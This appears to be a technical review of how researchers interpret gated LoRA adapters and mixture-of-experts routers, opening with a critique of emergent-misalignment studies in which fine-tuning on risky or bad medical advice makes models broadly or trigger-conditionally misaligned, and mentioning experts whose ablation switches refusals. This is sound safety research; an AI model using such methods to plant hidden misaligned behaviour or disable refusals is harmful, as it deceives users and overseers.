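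One control is to train on harmless data and see whether the same pattern appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this control in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained adapters on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, using 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe, then risky again, and others trained on safe, then risky, then safe. One set of runs used a rank-one adapter, and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

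In the rank-one adapter's first risky phase, c rose suddenly at about step 200, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in misalignment. In the later phases, c rose and fell repeatedly in increasingly large swings, whether the answers were risky or safe. Rao and colleagues report similar patterns in all their configurations and conclude that c may add nothing to what we know about the model's behaviour.

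This is good evidence against using rotation as a sign of misalignment, but weaker evidence that Turner and colleagues' original result was wrong, because the timing comparison uses rotation from the rank-one adapter but misalignment scores from the rank-32 runs. Also, a safe phase after a risky one starts from an adapter that is already misaligned, so the cleanest control is a fresh adapter trained only on safe answers.

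Two other findings give reason to doubt a close link between rotation and behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that behaviour changed well after the peak in gradient size that serves as an early warning. Turner and Soligo's team later trained a bare steering vector on bad medical advice, and it caused misalignment without the transition they had seen in LoRA adapters. They suspect that the transition is an artefact of training several parts at once. A rank-one adapter has two parts, A and B, that must adjust to each other.

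A difference between adapters trained on harmful and harmless data could reflect the length of the answers. Length affected an experiment by Rao and colleagues. They at first found that 40 safe examples were enough to realign a misaligned model, which then resisted becoming misaligned again. But their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after they matched the lengths, training on risky answers misaligned the model again.

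### A medical condition or a general shift

The adapters trained on bad medical advice could have learned either a conditional rule, "give bad advice if the question is medical", or a general shift towards misalignment. Both fit the training data, which contained only medical questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why models tend to learn the general shift.

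With ordinary training on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't limit the bad behavior to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. When the researchers mixed in enough good advice to eliminate general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

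They succeeded by adding a training penalty on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on non-medical text. KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

This worked for a rank-32 adapter, a rank-one adapter and a steering vector. The steering vector is the most important case for interpretation because it has no read direction and adds the same thing whatever the text is about. Its effect was still largely confined to medical questions, so the frozen model must have distinguished them from other questions. The frozen model played the same role in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, where a fixed vector made a model take risks only when a trigger was present.

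A further test of that vector suggests how a frozen model can do this. The researchers had added the vector at the last token. When they restored that token's attention queries to their original values at every layer, the trigger stopped working. The vector seems to have changed what the last token attended to, so that it picked up information from the trigger if there was one.

An adapter that seems to have a narrow effect may also have a general one that is too weak to notice. When Soligo and colleagues used a smaller penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became generally misaligned once the trained parameters were scaled up. With a larger penalty, scaling up had no such effect. Anyone who claims that an adapter acts only in one context should therefore repeat the test at several times the adapter's normal strength.

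Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data than the narrow solution, and with smaller parameters. Its loss also rose more slowly when they added random noise to the parameters. When they removed the penalty and continued training a narrow solution, it turned into the general one. In their talk, they cautioned that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise.

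A general shift fits purely medical data better than a medical rule does, possibly because the rule sometimes fails to detect that a question is medical. Suppose a general model gives every token of bad advice a probability of 0.8, while a narrow model gives 0.85 when it detects a medical question but only 0.01 for the 5% of questions it misses. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.81. But training minimises the average negative log probability, which is 0.22 for the general model and 0.38 for the narrow one. In this example, the narrow model would have to miss fewer than about 1.4% of questions to do better.

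This remains a hypothesis, and language models are good at recognising medical questions. The narrow model's higher loss is also partly expected, because its training had to satisfy an extra penalty. The model returned to the general solution once the penalty was removed, which is better evidence that training favours that solution. Minegishi et al. (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer a different explanation, that harmful training data strengthens features which overlap with other harmful features. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%.

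Models can learn a condition when the training data makes it clear. In an experiment from *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that introduced the effect, models that learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present also became broadly misaligned only when it was present. A learned shift can therefore be general, affecting many kinds of behavior, and also conditional, occurring only when a trigger is present.

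Using rank-one adapters may itself favour the general solution. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* argues that the constraints of LoRA could push a model towards a broad change of personality instead of a specific skill. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found some support for this in Qwen2.5-32B, where training on insecure code made 3.4% of answers misaligned with low-rank LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. But training on bad medical advice made about 24% of answers misaligned even with full fine-tuning, so low rank can't be the whole explanation for the medical adapters. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found the opposite trend in Gemma3-4B, where misalignment rose steadily with rank. The roles found in nine rank-one adapters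 may therefore not carry over to higher-rank adapters, even those trained on the same data.

Drake and Eberstadt also found that a direction's effect in a finished model doesn't predict its effect during training. Removing a misalignment direction from a model already trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But steering the model away from such a direction during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, while random directions caused no increase.

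Two of the adapters seem to specialise in medicine. One could test directly whether they respond to medical context by replacing each adapter's activation with its average, so that it adds the same vector to every token. If bad advice stayed confined to medical questions, the adapters' read vectors would not be what confines it. If it spread to other subjects or disappeared, the changes in activation would matter, and there would be much stronger evidence that the adapters respond to medical context.

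## Plotting component gates against a condition

The rank-one misalignment adapters had no gates, so researchers had to infer from activations which contexts each one served. Gated adapters make this explicit, with an update that depends on a condition c (leaving aside the constant α/r):

ΔW(c) = B diag(g(c)) A

The usual plot of such an adapter is a heatmap with the condition on the horizontal axis, the components on the vertical axis, and colour showing the gate value. If there are only a few components, each can have its own line, with height showing the gate value.

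A gate plot shows when a component is enabled, but not what it detects or whether the output depends on it. Some plots are even less informative because a person chose the gates before training.

Most of the examples below come from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. The model also takes a timestep t as input, which indicates how much noise is left. Generation usually runs from a high t, where the image is almost pure noise, down to 0.

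### Schedules chosen in advance

Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025), in *T-LoRA*, adapt an image model to a new subject using a single photograph. They first trained ordinary LoRA adapters on limited ranges of timesteps. Training on only the noisiest timesteps made the model memorise the photograph's pose and background, while training on only the cleaner half lost the subject's shape and fine details. They therefore let fewer components act when there is more noise:

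ΔW(t) = B Mₜ A

r(t) = ⌊(r − r_min)(T − t)/T⌋ + r_min

Here Mₜ is a diagonal matrix whose first r(t) entries are 1 and whose other entries are 0. T is the highest timestep, and the brackets mean rounding down. With T = 1,000, r = 64 and r_min = 32, 32 components are active at t = 1,000, 48 at t = 500 and 64 at t = 0. Component 40 switches on at t = 750 in every adapted layer, whatever the photograph shows, so the staircase in the gate plot is known before training.

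A component with a gate of 1 in this plot may have learned very little. For example, component 63 is on only when t is 31 or lower, so it is active in about 3% of training steps if training draws timesteps uniformly.

Closing a gate may also remove less than one would infer from the plot. Soboleva and colleagues found that the components of ordinary LoRA adapters overlap heavily, so those left on can reproduce much of the effect of those switched off. At rank 64, the mask alone raised the score for matching the text prompt from 0.232 to 0.240. Initializing the components to be orthogonal raised it further, to 0.256, with almost no loss of likeness to the subject. At rank 4, however, the mask did slightly better without orthogonal initialization. The orthogonal starting components aren't zero, so the method subtracts them from the update, and anyone measuring what a component adds has to do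 the same.

*LoRA-Diffusion* (Khazrak, Nejad and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite schedule for a language model that generates text by diffusion. Its adapters, which edit hidden vectors instead of weights, have rank 64 in the noisiest third of the timesteps, 32 in the middle third and 8 in the cleanest. The two gate plots would differ because the designers chose different schedules, although text and images may need different ones. Khazrak and colleagues also report that the learned edits have a higher effective rank (roughly, the number of directions in use) at noisy timesteps, which they consider consistent with their schedule. But the schedule itself limits the effective rank at clean timesteps, so training with the same rank at every timestep would be a fairer test.

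A schedule can also scale the whole update by one number. *TC-LoRA* (2025) describes an earlier method, Time-Varying LoRA, as doing this with a factor that depends on time. All the components then share one gate curve, so a plot can't distinguish them.

### Gates learned over timesteps

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Drop-in LoRA Conditioning on Attention Layers Will Improve Your Diffusion Model*, learn the gates, although they train the image model along with the adapters instead of freezing it. Their TimeLoRA mixes m small adapters:

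ΔW(t) = ω₁(t)B₁A₁ + … + ωₘ(t)BₘAₘ

Each small adapter has rank 4, so its four components share a gate and aren't individually identifiable. The weights ω come from a table with an entry for every adapter and timestep. Choi and colleagues assign each adapter a timestep and initialise its weight to 1 there, with a linear fall to 0 at the timesteps assigned to its neighbours. The plot therefore has a diagonal of peaks before any training, as if each adapter had specialised in one stage of generation, so only departures from those initial peaks are evidence of learning.

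The obvious control is to start from random weights, but in a small test on handwritten digits, a model trained this way had not converged after 100 epochs. Moving the initial peaks to other timesteps might work better. If the task determines the pattern, training should produce similar curves from the original and the moved peaks.

Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which a small network computes the weights from the noise level. They plotted the cosine similarity between the sets of weights at every pair of timesteps, before and after training. The plot had no visible pattern before training, but afterwards neighbouring timesteps had similarities close to 1. They conclude that nearby timesteps use similar weights, as they had expected. The comparison with the starting values is good evidence that training produced the pattern, but it doesn't show what any of the small adapters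 does. The exact similarities also depend on the arbitrary scale of each adapter's weights.

Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TimeStep Master*, begin by training a separate LoRA adapter for each of several equal ranges of timesteps, usually eight, and another adapter for all timesteps. They then freeze these adapters and learn a gate for the general one:

ΔW = B₁A₁ + G(z, t) B₂A₂, where G(z, t) = F(z) + E(t)

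B₁A₁ is the adapter for the current range, and B₂A₂ is the general one. F is a linear layer applied to the input features z, and E is a table with one entry per timestep. In a plot, the eight specialised adapters would appear as blocks that are fully on or fully off by design. Only the general adapter's gate is learned.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this gate by removing one input at a time. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score for drawing objects in the right colours was 57.1 with both inputs, 53.6 with only the features and 51.4 with only the timestep. The specialised adapters alone scored 56.5, so adding the general adapter with a one-input gate was worse than leaving it out. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the gate needs both inputs, and most of their other scores support this.

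A single line against the timestep would hide differences between images, so a good plot would also show the spread over many images. Plotting E(t) alone would be misleading because the features also change as the noise clears.

A plot should mark the conditions that training covered. In one experiment from the same work, Zhuang and colleagues trained a model to generate images in four steps, at timesteps 999, 749, 499 and 249. If the gate was trained only at those timesteps, the rest of table E would still hold its starting values, and a smooth curve through all 1,000 timesteps would show almost entirely untrained values.

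*HyperAlign* (2026) uses a network to generate new LoRA weights at each timestep. Its plots show the weights moving steadily away from those at the first timestep, and it concludes that different stages of generation require functionally distinct adaptations. The plots don't establish this, because weights can change even when they don't need to. A direct test would reuse one timestep's weights at all the others and measure how much worse the images become.

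### Gates that depend on the token

The condition can also be the input itself. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Utilization of Low-Rank Adaptation via Conditioned Gating*, introduce U-LoRA, which computes a new set of gates for every token. It projects the token's vector to r numbers, f, and computes

g = f + P(f) + Q(s) + m

P and Q are learned linear maps, s summarises f over the sequence, and m is a running average of s from training that stays fixed afterwards. The gates aren't limited to values between 0 and 1, so they can't be described as open or closed. Multiplying an activation of −3 by a gate of −2 gives 6, and so does multiplying an activation of 3 by a gate of 2, but a plot of the gates alone would show these two cases in opposite colours.

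Yang and colleagues multiplied each component's gate by its activation and compared the products for the word "book" in "I can book a flight" and "This is a good book". At each layer, they scaled each sentence's vector of r products to length 1, plotted the difference between the two vectors for every component, and calculated their cosine similarity. In most layers, the vectors were more similar with ordinary LoRA than with U-LoRA. They conclude that U-LoRA makes component use depend more on context, and that its summary of the sequence keeps this use coherent from layer to layer.

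One pair of sentences is weak evidence for this. The two uses of "book" differ in position and surrounding words as well as meaning, so the comparison also needs pairs in which the meaning stays the same. The plotted values also leave out the write vectors, so for ordinary LoRA the similarity depends partly on an arbitrary choice of factors. Comparing the vectors that the adapters add to the layer's output would include the write vectors and remove this dependence.

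The evidence that the gates improve performance is better. When Yang and colleagues removed the token-specific part, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 84.0% to 79.0%, close to ordinary LoRA's 78.5%. This drop doesn't show whether the gates help by separating word meanings.

A plot can also make a gate seem to recognise something even if it doesn't. *RoPeSLR* (2026), a method for faster attention in video models, maps a gate's values across the frame at five layers and ten timesteps. The outlines of an aeroplane and a runway sharpen as the noise clears, and the paper concludes that the gate responds to the video's semantic content. But the model's internal features differ between aeroplane and sky, so even a random projection of them would probably show the outlines. The gate map should appear beside such a projection for comparison.

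### Gates without a condition

Li and Zhu (2026), in *Diffu-LoRA*, use gates to decide which components to keep. Their update has the form U diag(g) V, with

gᵢ = 2/(1 + e^(−zᵢ))

Each zᵢ starts at 0, so every gate starts at 1 and can move between 0 and 2. Training fits the components on one part of the data and the gates on another. Over 12 rounds, the method reduces each transformer block from 192 components to 96 by removing the eight with the lowest gates in each round. It then multiplies the remaining gates into the weights, so the finished adapter has no gates to plot.

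Li and Zhu support the method with image scores. For three subjects, skipping the pruning slightly lowered the match between image and prompt, for example from 0.277 to 0.274 for a teapot. This suggests that the pruning did no harm. It does not suggest that a component with a low gate is unimportant, because such a component can still have long read and write vectors.

The gates may also have differed very little. Li and Zhu report a starting learning rate of 0.0005, 200 training steps, and a first round of pruning after 20 steps. Their optimiser typically changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. If the gates used the same learning rate, they would have been within about 0.5% of 1 at the first pruning and within about 2.5% at the end. A colour scale fitted to the data would make those differences look large, while a scale from 0 to 2 would show almost a single colour.

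Constant gates are also useful as a control. *SpectralDiT* (2026), which adjusts coarse and fine detail in an image model, defines one gate that depends on the timestep and another that is a learned constant. If an adapter with constant gates performs as well as one with varying gates, the variation in the plot isn't needed for the task.

### Gates and contributions

Because an open gate adds almost nothing when the activation is near zero, a gate plot should appear beside a plot of each component's contribution:

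contribution = |gᵢ(c)| × |aᵢ·x| × ‖bᵢ‖

Including the length of the write vector, ‖bᵢ‖, removes the dependence on the gate's arbitrary height. The following example has two components and two timesteps.

| | Gate | Typical size of activation | Length of write vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1, noisy timestep | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Component 2, noisy timestep | 0.3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
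| Component 1, clean timestep | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Component 2, clean timestep | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Component 1 is higher at both timesteps in the gate plot, but component 2 is higher at both in the contribution plot, and at the noisy timestep it contributes ten times as much as component 1. As the noise clears, component 1's gate falls but its contribution rises, and component 2 does the opposite. This can happen because the layer's inputs, and therefore its activations, change with the noise level.

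When gates depend on the input, the contribution has to be calculated for each input before averaging. Suppose a gate is 1 on half the tokens, where the activation is 0, and 0 on the other half, where the activation is 4. The component never adds anything, but multiplying the average gate by the average activation gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. Large contributions from different components can cancel, so it also helps to plot the length of the whole update, ‖ΔW(c)x‖.

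Averaging over layers can hide a pattern. If a gate rises from 0 to 1 in one layer and falls from 1 to 0 in another, the average is a flat line at 0.5. Averaging over training runs is even riskier, because component 3 in one run doesn't correspond to component 3 in the next. Each layer and random seed should have its own panel before any averaging.

The plot should also show the starting gate values and shade the conditions that training rarely or never covered. The axis label should show which end is noisy, because timesteps count down during generation in *T-LoRA* and up in *RoPeSLR*.

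### Do routers specialise by topic?

A mixture of LoRA experts has several adapters and a router, a small network that weights them for each input:

ΔW(x) = p₁(x)B₁A₁ + … + pₘ(x)BₘAₘ

The router often uses a softmax, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. One expert's weight can therefore fall simply because another's has risen, so the router's raw scores are worth plotting too. Khazrak and colleagues include a softmax router that chooses between task adapters based on the instruction, but they leave testing it on separately trained adapters to future work.

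Researchers have studied routers in more depth in mixture-of-experts language models, which replace each MLP block with many parallel networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Plots of how often each expert handles text on each topic are gate plots with topic as the condition. Researchers disagree about whether these plots show that experts specialise by topic.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, note that reports on several open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OLMoE, describe different experts being active on different kinds of text. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, cite stronger evidence from interventions. In one, researchers removed half of a model's experts and the model kept most of its ability to write code. In another, ablating a small set of experts reliably switched a model's refusals of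 unsafe requests on or off. However, Mixtral's developers found no obvious relation between topic and expert, and other researchers have described a "standing committee" of experts that does most of the processing on every subject.

Wang and colleagues argue that any specialisation comes from the model's hidden vectors, not the router. A router multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. They confirmed this in five models. But tokens with very different vectors can also go to the same experts.

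They then ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the tokens. Two models' solutions to the same question shared about 60% of these experts, no more than one model's solutions to different questions did, so who wrote the text mattered about as much as which question it answered. But all the questions were mathematical, so this doesn't rule out experts that specialise in mathematics as a whole. Wang and colleagues found that mathematical and general web text tended to have different hidden vectors, which they say is why different domains use different experts.

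The pattern can also depend on when researchers record it. In the later layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them. The patterns diverged once the model began answering the question. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but its loss on generated answers rose much more. A plot made only from prompts would have missed what the other 20 experts do.

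Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert specialises in a collection of narrow, unrelated subjects. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average. They argue that an expert with a single topic should have one group, and that random assignment would give about 16.6. One expert responded to both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

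These figures make it unlikely that most experts have a single topic, but neither comparison value is quite right. A broad topic such as medicine could cover several of the 50 groups, so an expert specializing in it might score well above 1. The random value is correct only if the groups are equally large, and unequal groups would lower it. Shuffling the features between experts would give a better baseline.

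The evidence from interventions is compatible with this account, since an expert can be essential for code or refusals and still do many other things. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert may often be active on Spanish text even though Spanish accounts for only a small part of its activity on a broader mix of text. To call a LoRA expert "the Spanish adapter", a researcher would need to know both how often the router chooses it for Spanish text and how much of its total contribution is on Spanish text.

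Lasy and colleagues also report a result that seems to favour gates over contributions for predicting when the router will choose an expert. They had a language model describe each expert from example passages, then tested whether the description predicted the router's choices. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions scored 0.42 when the examples had the highest gates, and 0.38 when they had the highest gate multiplied by the size of the expert's output. Always answering yes would score 0.26. The comparison isn't exact, because the second method also used a list of words that the expert promotes. More importantly, the test covers only when the router chooses an expert, which is what gates indicate. Examples with the largest contributions might well do better in a test of how each expert changes the output.

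## A worked case: an adapter gated by image resolution

ScaleEarth is a system that answers questions about aerial and satellite images. Its adapter contains learned gates that depend on how much ground each pixel covers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapter, Every Resolution*, report gate curves, controls and component probes for this one adapter, so the evidence from each can be checked against the others. They conclude that the gates "self-organise" into three groups, for objects, structures and the meaning of whole scenes. Most of the objections below are inferences from their formula and tables, not points they make.

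### How the gates depend on resolution

Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. They fine-tuned the whole model on remote-sensing images, froze it, and added a rank-64 adapter called CS-HLoRA to seven matrices in every block of the language model. The update has the gated form B diag(h(s)) A, and the gate on component k is

hₖ(s) = σ(α(τₖ − s)), where s = log₁₀(metres per pixel)

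Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The threshold τₖ is the value of s at which gate k is half open. The sharpness α, which is unrelated to the constant in ordinary LoRA, sets how abruptly the gates of one matrix close. Training adjusts both, starting from α = 5 and these thresholds:

| Group | Components | Starting threshold | Gate half open at |
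|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0–10 | 0 | 1 m per pixel |
| Structure | 11–31 | 1 | 10 m per pixel |
| Semantic | 32–63 | 4 | 10 km per pixel |

Because α is positive, every gate can only fall as the pixels get larger, so no component can open for coarse images and close for fine ones, regardless of the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their method description that the groups are nested rather than disjoint, so a fine image uses all three. But when they discuss the trained gates, they describe a "partition" in which the semantic group is active at coarser regional scales.

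The formula gives the actual values. After training, the average thresholds of the three groups were 0.07, 1.09 and 4.02. With α = 5, a component at its group's average would have these gates:

| Metres per pixel | Object | Structure | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.61 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 1.000 |

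The training images range from about 0.06 m to 10 m per pixel. The semantic gate stays open over that whole range, so it can't select coarse images over fine ones. It would start to close only when a single pixel covered several kilometres. The semantic components, which were given that name before training, are in effect an ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter.

The structure gate doesn't vary much either, and is still about 0.89 at 4.7 m, which is near the coarse end of the training images finer than 10 m. The structure and semantic gates therefore differ mainly on the 10 m images, which make up 28% of the examples, and even there by less than a factor of two. Components with equal gate curves can be mixed without changing the adapter's behavior. Because these two curves are nearly equal, quite different structure and semantic components would produce almost the same behavior. Only the object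 group's gate changes a lot within the data.

### Did the gates organise themselves?

To support the claim of self-organisation, Zhang and colleagues trained the adapter from several sets of starting thresholds and compared the group averages afterwards.

| Start (object / structure / semantic) | After training | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 / 0.5 / 3.5 | −0.28 / 0.67 / 3.58 | +0.22 / +0.17 / +0.08 |
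| 0 / 1 / 4 (default) | 0.07 / 1.09 / 4.02 | +0.07 / +0.09 / +0.02 |
| 0.5 / 1.5 / 4.5 | 0.34 / 1.38 / 4.47 | −0.16 / −0.12 / −0.03 |
| Random | Ordering not recovered | – |

In the default run, the gates ended almost exactly where they began, so a plot of their curves would show three well-separated groups both before and after training. The runs from other starting points are more informative, and they mostly count against the claim. Every group in the shifted sets stayed closer to its own start than to the default, although the object group in the first row moved nearly halfway to the default.

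Weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each training step, could have distorted this comparison, because it ordinarily pulls every threshold towards zero, the default for the object group. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by making the decay pull towards each run's starting values instead, as *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) recommends for keeping a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained weights. With the reported settings, this pull is too weak to explain why the thresholds stayed in place. Over the whole run, it would close only about 0.03% of the distance back to the start.

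A more likely reason is that the thresholds couldn't have moved far. The optimiser belongs to the Adam family, and *Adam* (2014) shows that the learning rate roughly limits the size of each step. Zhang and colleagues trained for one pass over 1.49 million examples in batches of 256, which is about 5,800 steps. Their learning rate peaked at 0.0001 and averaged about half that. If the thresholds used the same rate as the rest of the adapter, none of them could have moved by much more than 0.3 in total.

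The random run started with thresholds drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical semantic component would have had to move about 4 units to reach its default value, but it could move only 0.3. The failure to recover the ordering therefore doesn't show which thresholds the data favours, and neither does the fact that the default run's thresholds stayed close to where they started.

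The movements in the shifted runs are the best evidence for Zhang and colleagues. The object thresholds moved up from −0.5 and down from 0.5, both times by more than half the largest distance available, which suggests a real pull towards a value in between. The semantic group shows roughly how much movement to expect without such a pull. At 10 m per pixel, gates with thresholds of 3.5 and 4.5 differ by less than four parts in a million, so the images provide practically no reason to prefer either, yet the semantic averages moved by up to 0.08 towards 4. The default run's movements of 0.07 and 0.09 are about the same size and may mean nothing, but the shifted object groups' movements of 0.22 and 0.16 are probably meaningful.

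The random start also makes component numbers arbitrary, because only the starting thresholds link components 0–10 to objects. An object-like group could then form from components 3, 17, 40 and 58, and averages over the old number ranges would miss it. A fair comparison would match components after training, by their gate curves and by what they read from the input.

Evidence of self-organisation would be clumps in the thresholds, separated by gaps and in similar places across random seeds. Sorting the components by threshold wouldn't be enough, because any 64 numbers can be sorted and cut into low, middle and high groups. The thresholds would need a much higher learning rate or a much longer run to have a chance of forming clumps. They should also start within the range of the data, since a gate that begins fully open on every image receives almost no signal to move.

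Audio researchers have seen the same pattern. Some speech recognition systems learn the filters that split sound into frequency bands, usually starting from the mel scale, which imitates human hearing. The learned filters tend to stay near the mel scale, which could mean that the scale suits the task or that training does not move the filters far from where they start. *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn* (Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte, 2023) tested this by training 40 filters from four different starting points, one of them random and deliberately poor, to detect speech and to identify birds. In the speech task, the filters kept the overall shape they started with. In the bird task they moved more, but only the random filters clearly changed their overall arrangement.

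Filters with a bad start did not move to a better one, so a good start does not explain why the filters stayed put. Performance suffered, with the random filters scoring 0.807 on speech detection after training and the best of the others 0.862. Anderson and colleagues attribute the lack of movement to the optimisation. ScaleEarth's thresholds look like a similar case, except that the reported learning rate is enough to explain why they didn't move.

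### What the controls establish

The evidence on whether resolution-dependent gates help is much stronger than the evidence on whether they organise themselves. Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks: OmniEarth-Bench, which covers many branches of Earth science, and XLRS-Bench-lite, a set of questions about very large aerial images. Scores on both had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points across three seeds.

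| Change to the adapter | Benchmark | Full adapter | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution labels shuffled | OmniEarth-Bench | 40.71 | 31.4 |
| Plain LoRA of the same rank | XLRS-Bench-lite | 58.0 | 53.8 |
| Random starting thresholds | XLRS-Bench-lite | 58.0 | 54.5 |
| Gates fixed at their 1 m values | XLRS-Bench-lite | 58.0 | 56.6 |

Shuffling the labels is the most useful of these controls. The gates can vary as freely as before, but the resolution they receive no longer belongs to the image. The score fell by more than nine points, to slightly below the 31.98 that plain LoRA reached on the same benchmark. So the benefit depends on giving the gates resolutions that match the images, rather than simply on having gates.

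The match could still matter for either of two reasons, because a resolution label also reveals which dataset an image came from. The gates could help by adjusting the model to physical scale, or by switching between patterns specific to each dataset, such as the kinds of question it contains. *RSVQA* (2020) built separate question sets from low- and high-resolution images, and the family of datasets that grew out of it provides about three quarters of ScaleEarth's training examples, at only two resolutions, 0.15 m and 10 m. Another source, a collection of Chinese city scenes, is always at 1.01 m. Shuffling the labels destroys information about both scale and dataset. To separate the two, one could shuffle labels only within PatternNet, whose images range from 0.06 m to 4.7 m. If performance did not drop, the label would be working mainly as a dataset tag.

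Together, the gates, thresholds and resolution estimates add about four points over plain LoRA on XLRS-Bench-lite. Results on OmniEarth-Bench give little support to simpler explanations for their success. Writing the resolution into the prompt raised plain LoRA's score there only to 32.60, and training plain LoRA alongside a head that accurately predicted resolution gave 32.55. The model apparently had access to the resolution in both cases but made little use of it.

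Other ways of conditioning on resolution recovered much of the gain. FiLM, which rescales and shifts a layer's activations based on the resolution, scored 36.28. Three separate adapters, one for each band of resolutions, scored 37.89. These results support resolution-dependent adaptation in general, and only the remaining gap of about three points supports the sigmoid gates in particular.

Zhang and colleagues take the 3.5-point loss from random thresholds as a sign that the physically motivated start matters. But it may matter simply because the random start leaves the model with a smaller adapter at every resolution, and a far smaller one on coarse images. At 10 m per pixel, the 64 gates add up to about 43 with the default start, because the whole semantic group is open. With thresholds drawn from the bell curve described above, they add up to only about 11, because hardly any component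 starts with a threshold above 2. At 0.15 m, the gates add up to nearly 64 with the default start and about 50 with the random one. A better control would spread the thresholds without forming groups, while keeping the sum of the gates at each resolution about the same.

The number and size of the groups matter less than one would expect if the data really contained three kinds of component. Starting with four groups instead of three gave scores of 57.7 on XLRS-Bench-lite and 40.40 on OmniEarth-Bench, each about one standard deviation below the default. Shifting all the thresholds by half a unit in either direction lowered scores by at most 0.7 points.

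Another variant, whose results are harder to explain, had only two object components and two structure components in each matrix. The other 60 were semantic components, whose gates never close, so almost the entire adapter was ordinary LoRA. Yet it scored 38.60 on OmniEarth-Bench, keeping about three quarters of the full adapter's advantage over plain LoRA. Either the four gated components in each matrix produce most of that advantage, or the variant differs from plain LoRA in some other way that helps. On XLRS-Bench-lite, it kept about half of the advantage.

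Fixing the gates at 1 m, ScaleEarth's fallback resolution, lowered the score by only 1.4 points overall and 2.4 points on the finest images (0.05 to 0.1 m). ScaleEarth normally estimates the resolution from the image when nobody supplies it. Fixed gates turn the adapter into plain LoRA, yet it kept two thirds of its advantage over the plain LoRA baseline on this benchmark. If the gates varied during training and were fixed only for the test, most of their benefit came from how they affected training, not from adjusting to each image at test time.

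### Giving the model a false resolution

In the most direct test of the gates, Zhang and colleagues kept each image and question the same and changed only the resolution value they gave the model. They used 2,000 questions from the high-resolution RSVQA set, where every image is at 0.15 m, and tried 13 values from 0.01 m to 30 m.

| Adapter | Accuracy near 0.15 m | Response to false values |
|---|---|---|
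| CS-HLoRA | about 86% | Falls smoothly on both sides, to the low 60s near 1 m |
| Three adapters, one per resolution band | about 81% | Changes in steps at the band boundaries |
| FiLM | about 79% | Falls on both sides |
| Plain LoRA with resolution in the prompt | 76–78% | Nearly flat |
| Plain LoRA | 74–76% | Nearly flat |

This intervention shows that changing the resolution value given to CS-HLoRA changes its answers, which no gate plot can establish, and that the true value gives the best answers. It doesn't support the division into objects, structures and scenes, since FiLM has no such groups and also does best with the true value.

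The peak may also be weaker evidence about physical scale than it seems. The adapter was trained on questions from the same dataset, always with images at 0.15 m. In about a fifth of cases the gates received the model's own estimate instead, presumably close to 0.15 m. The components were therefore never trained to answer these questions with the gates set for 1 m. Any adapter trained this way might do best at the setting it was trained with. Accuracy at 1 m fell well below that of plain LoRA, which has no gates.

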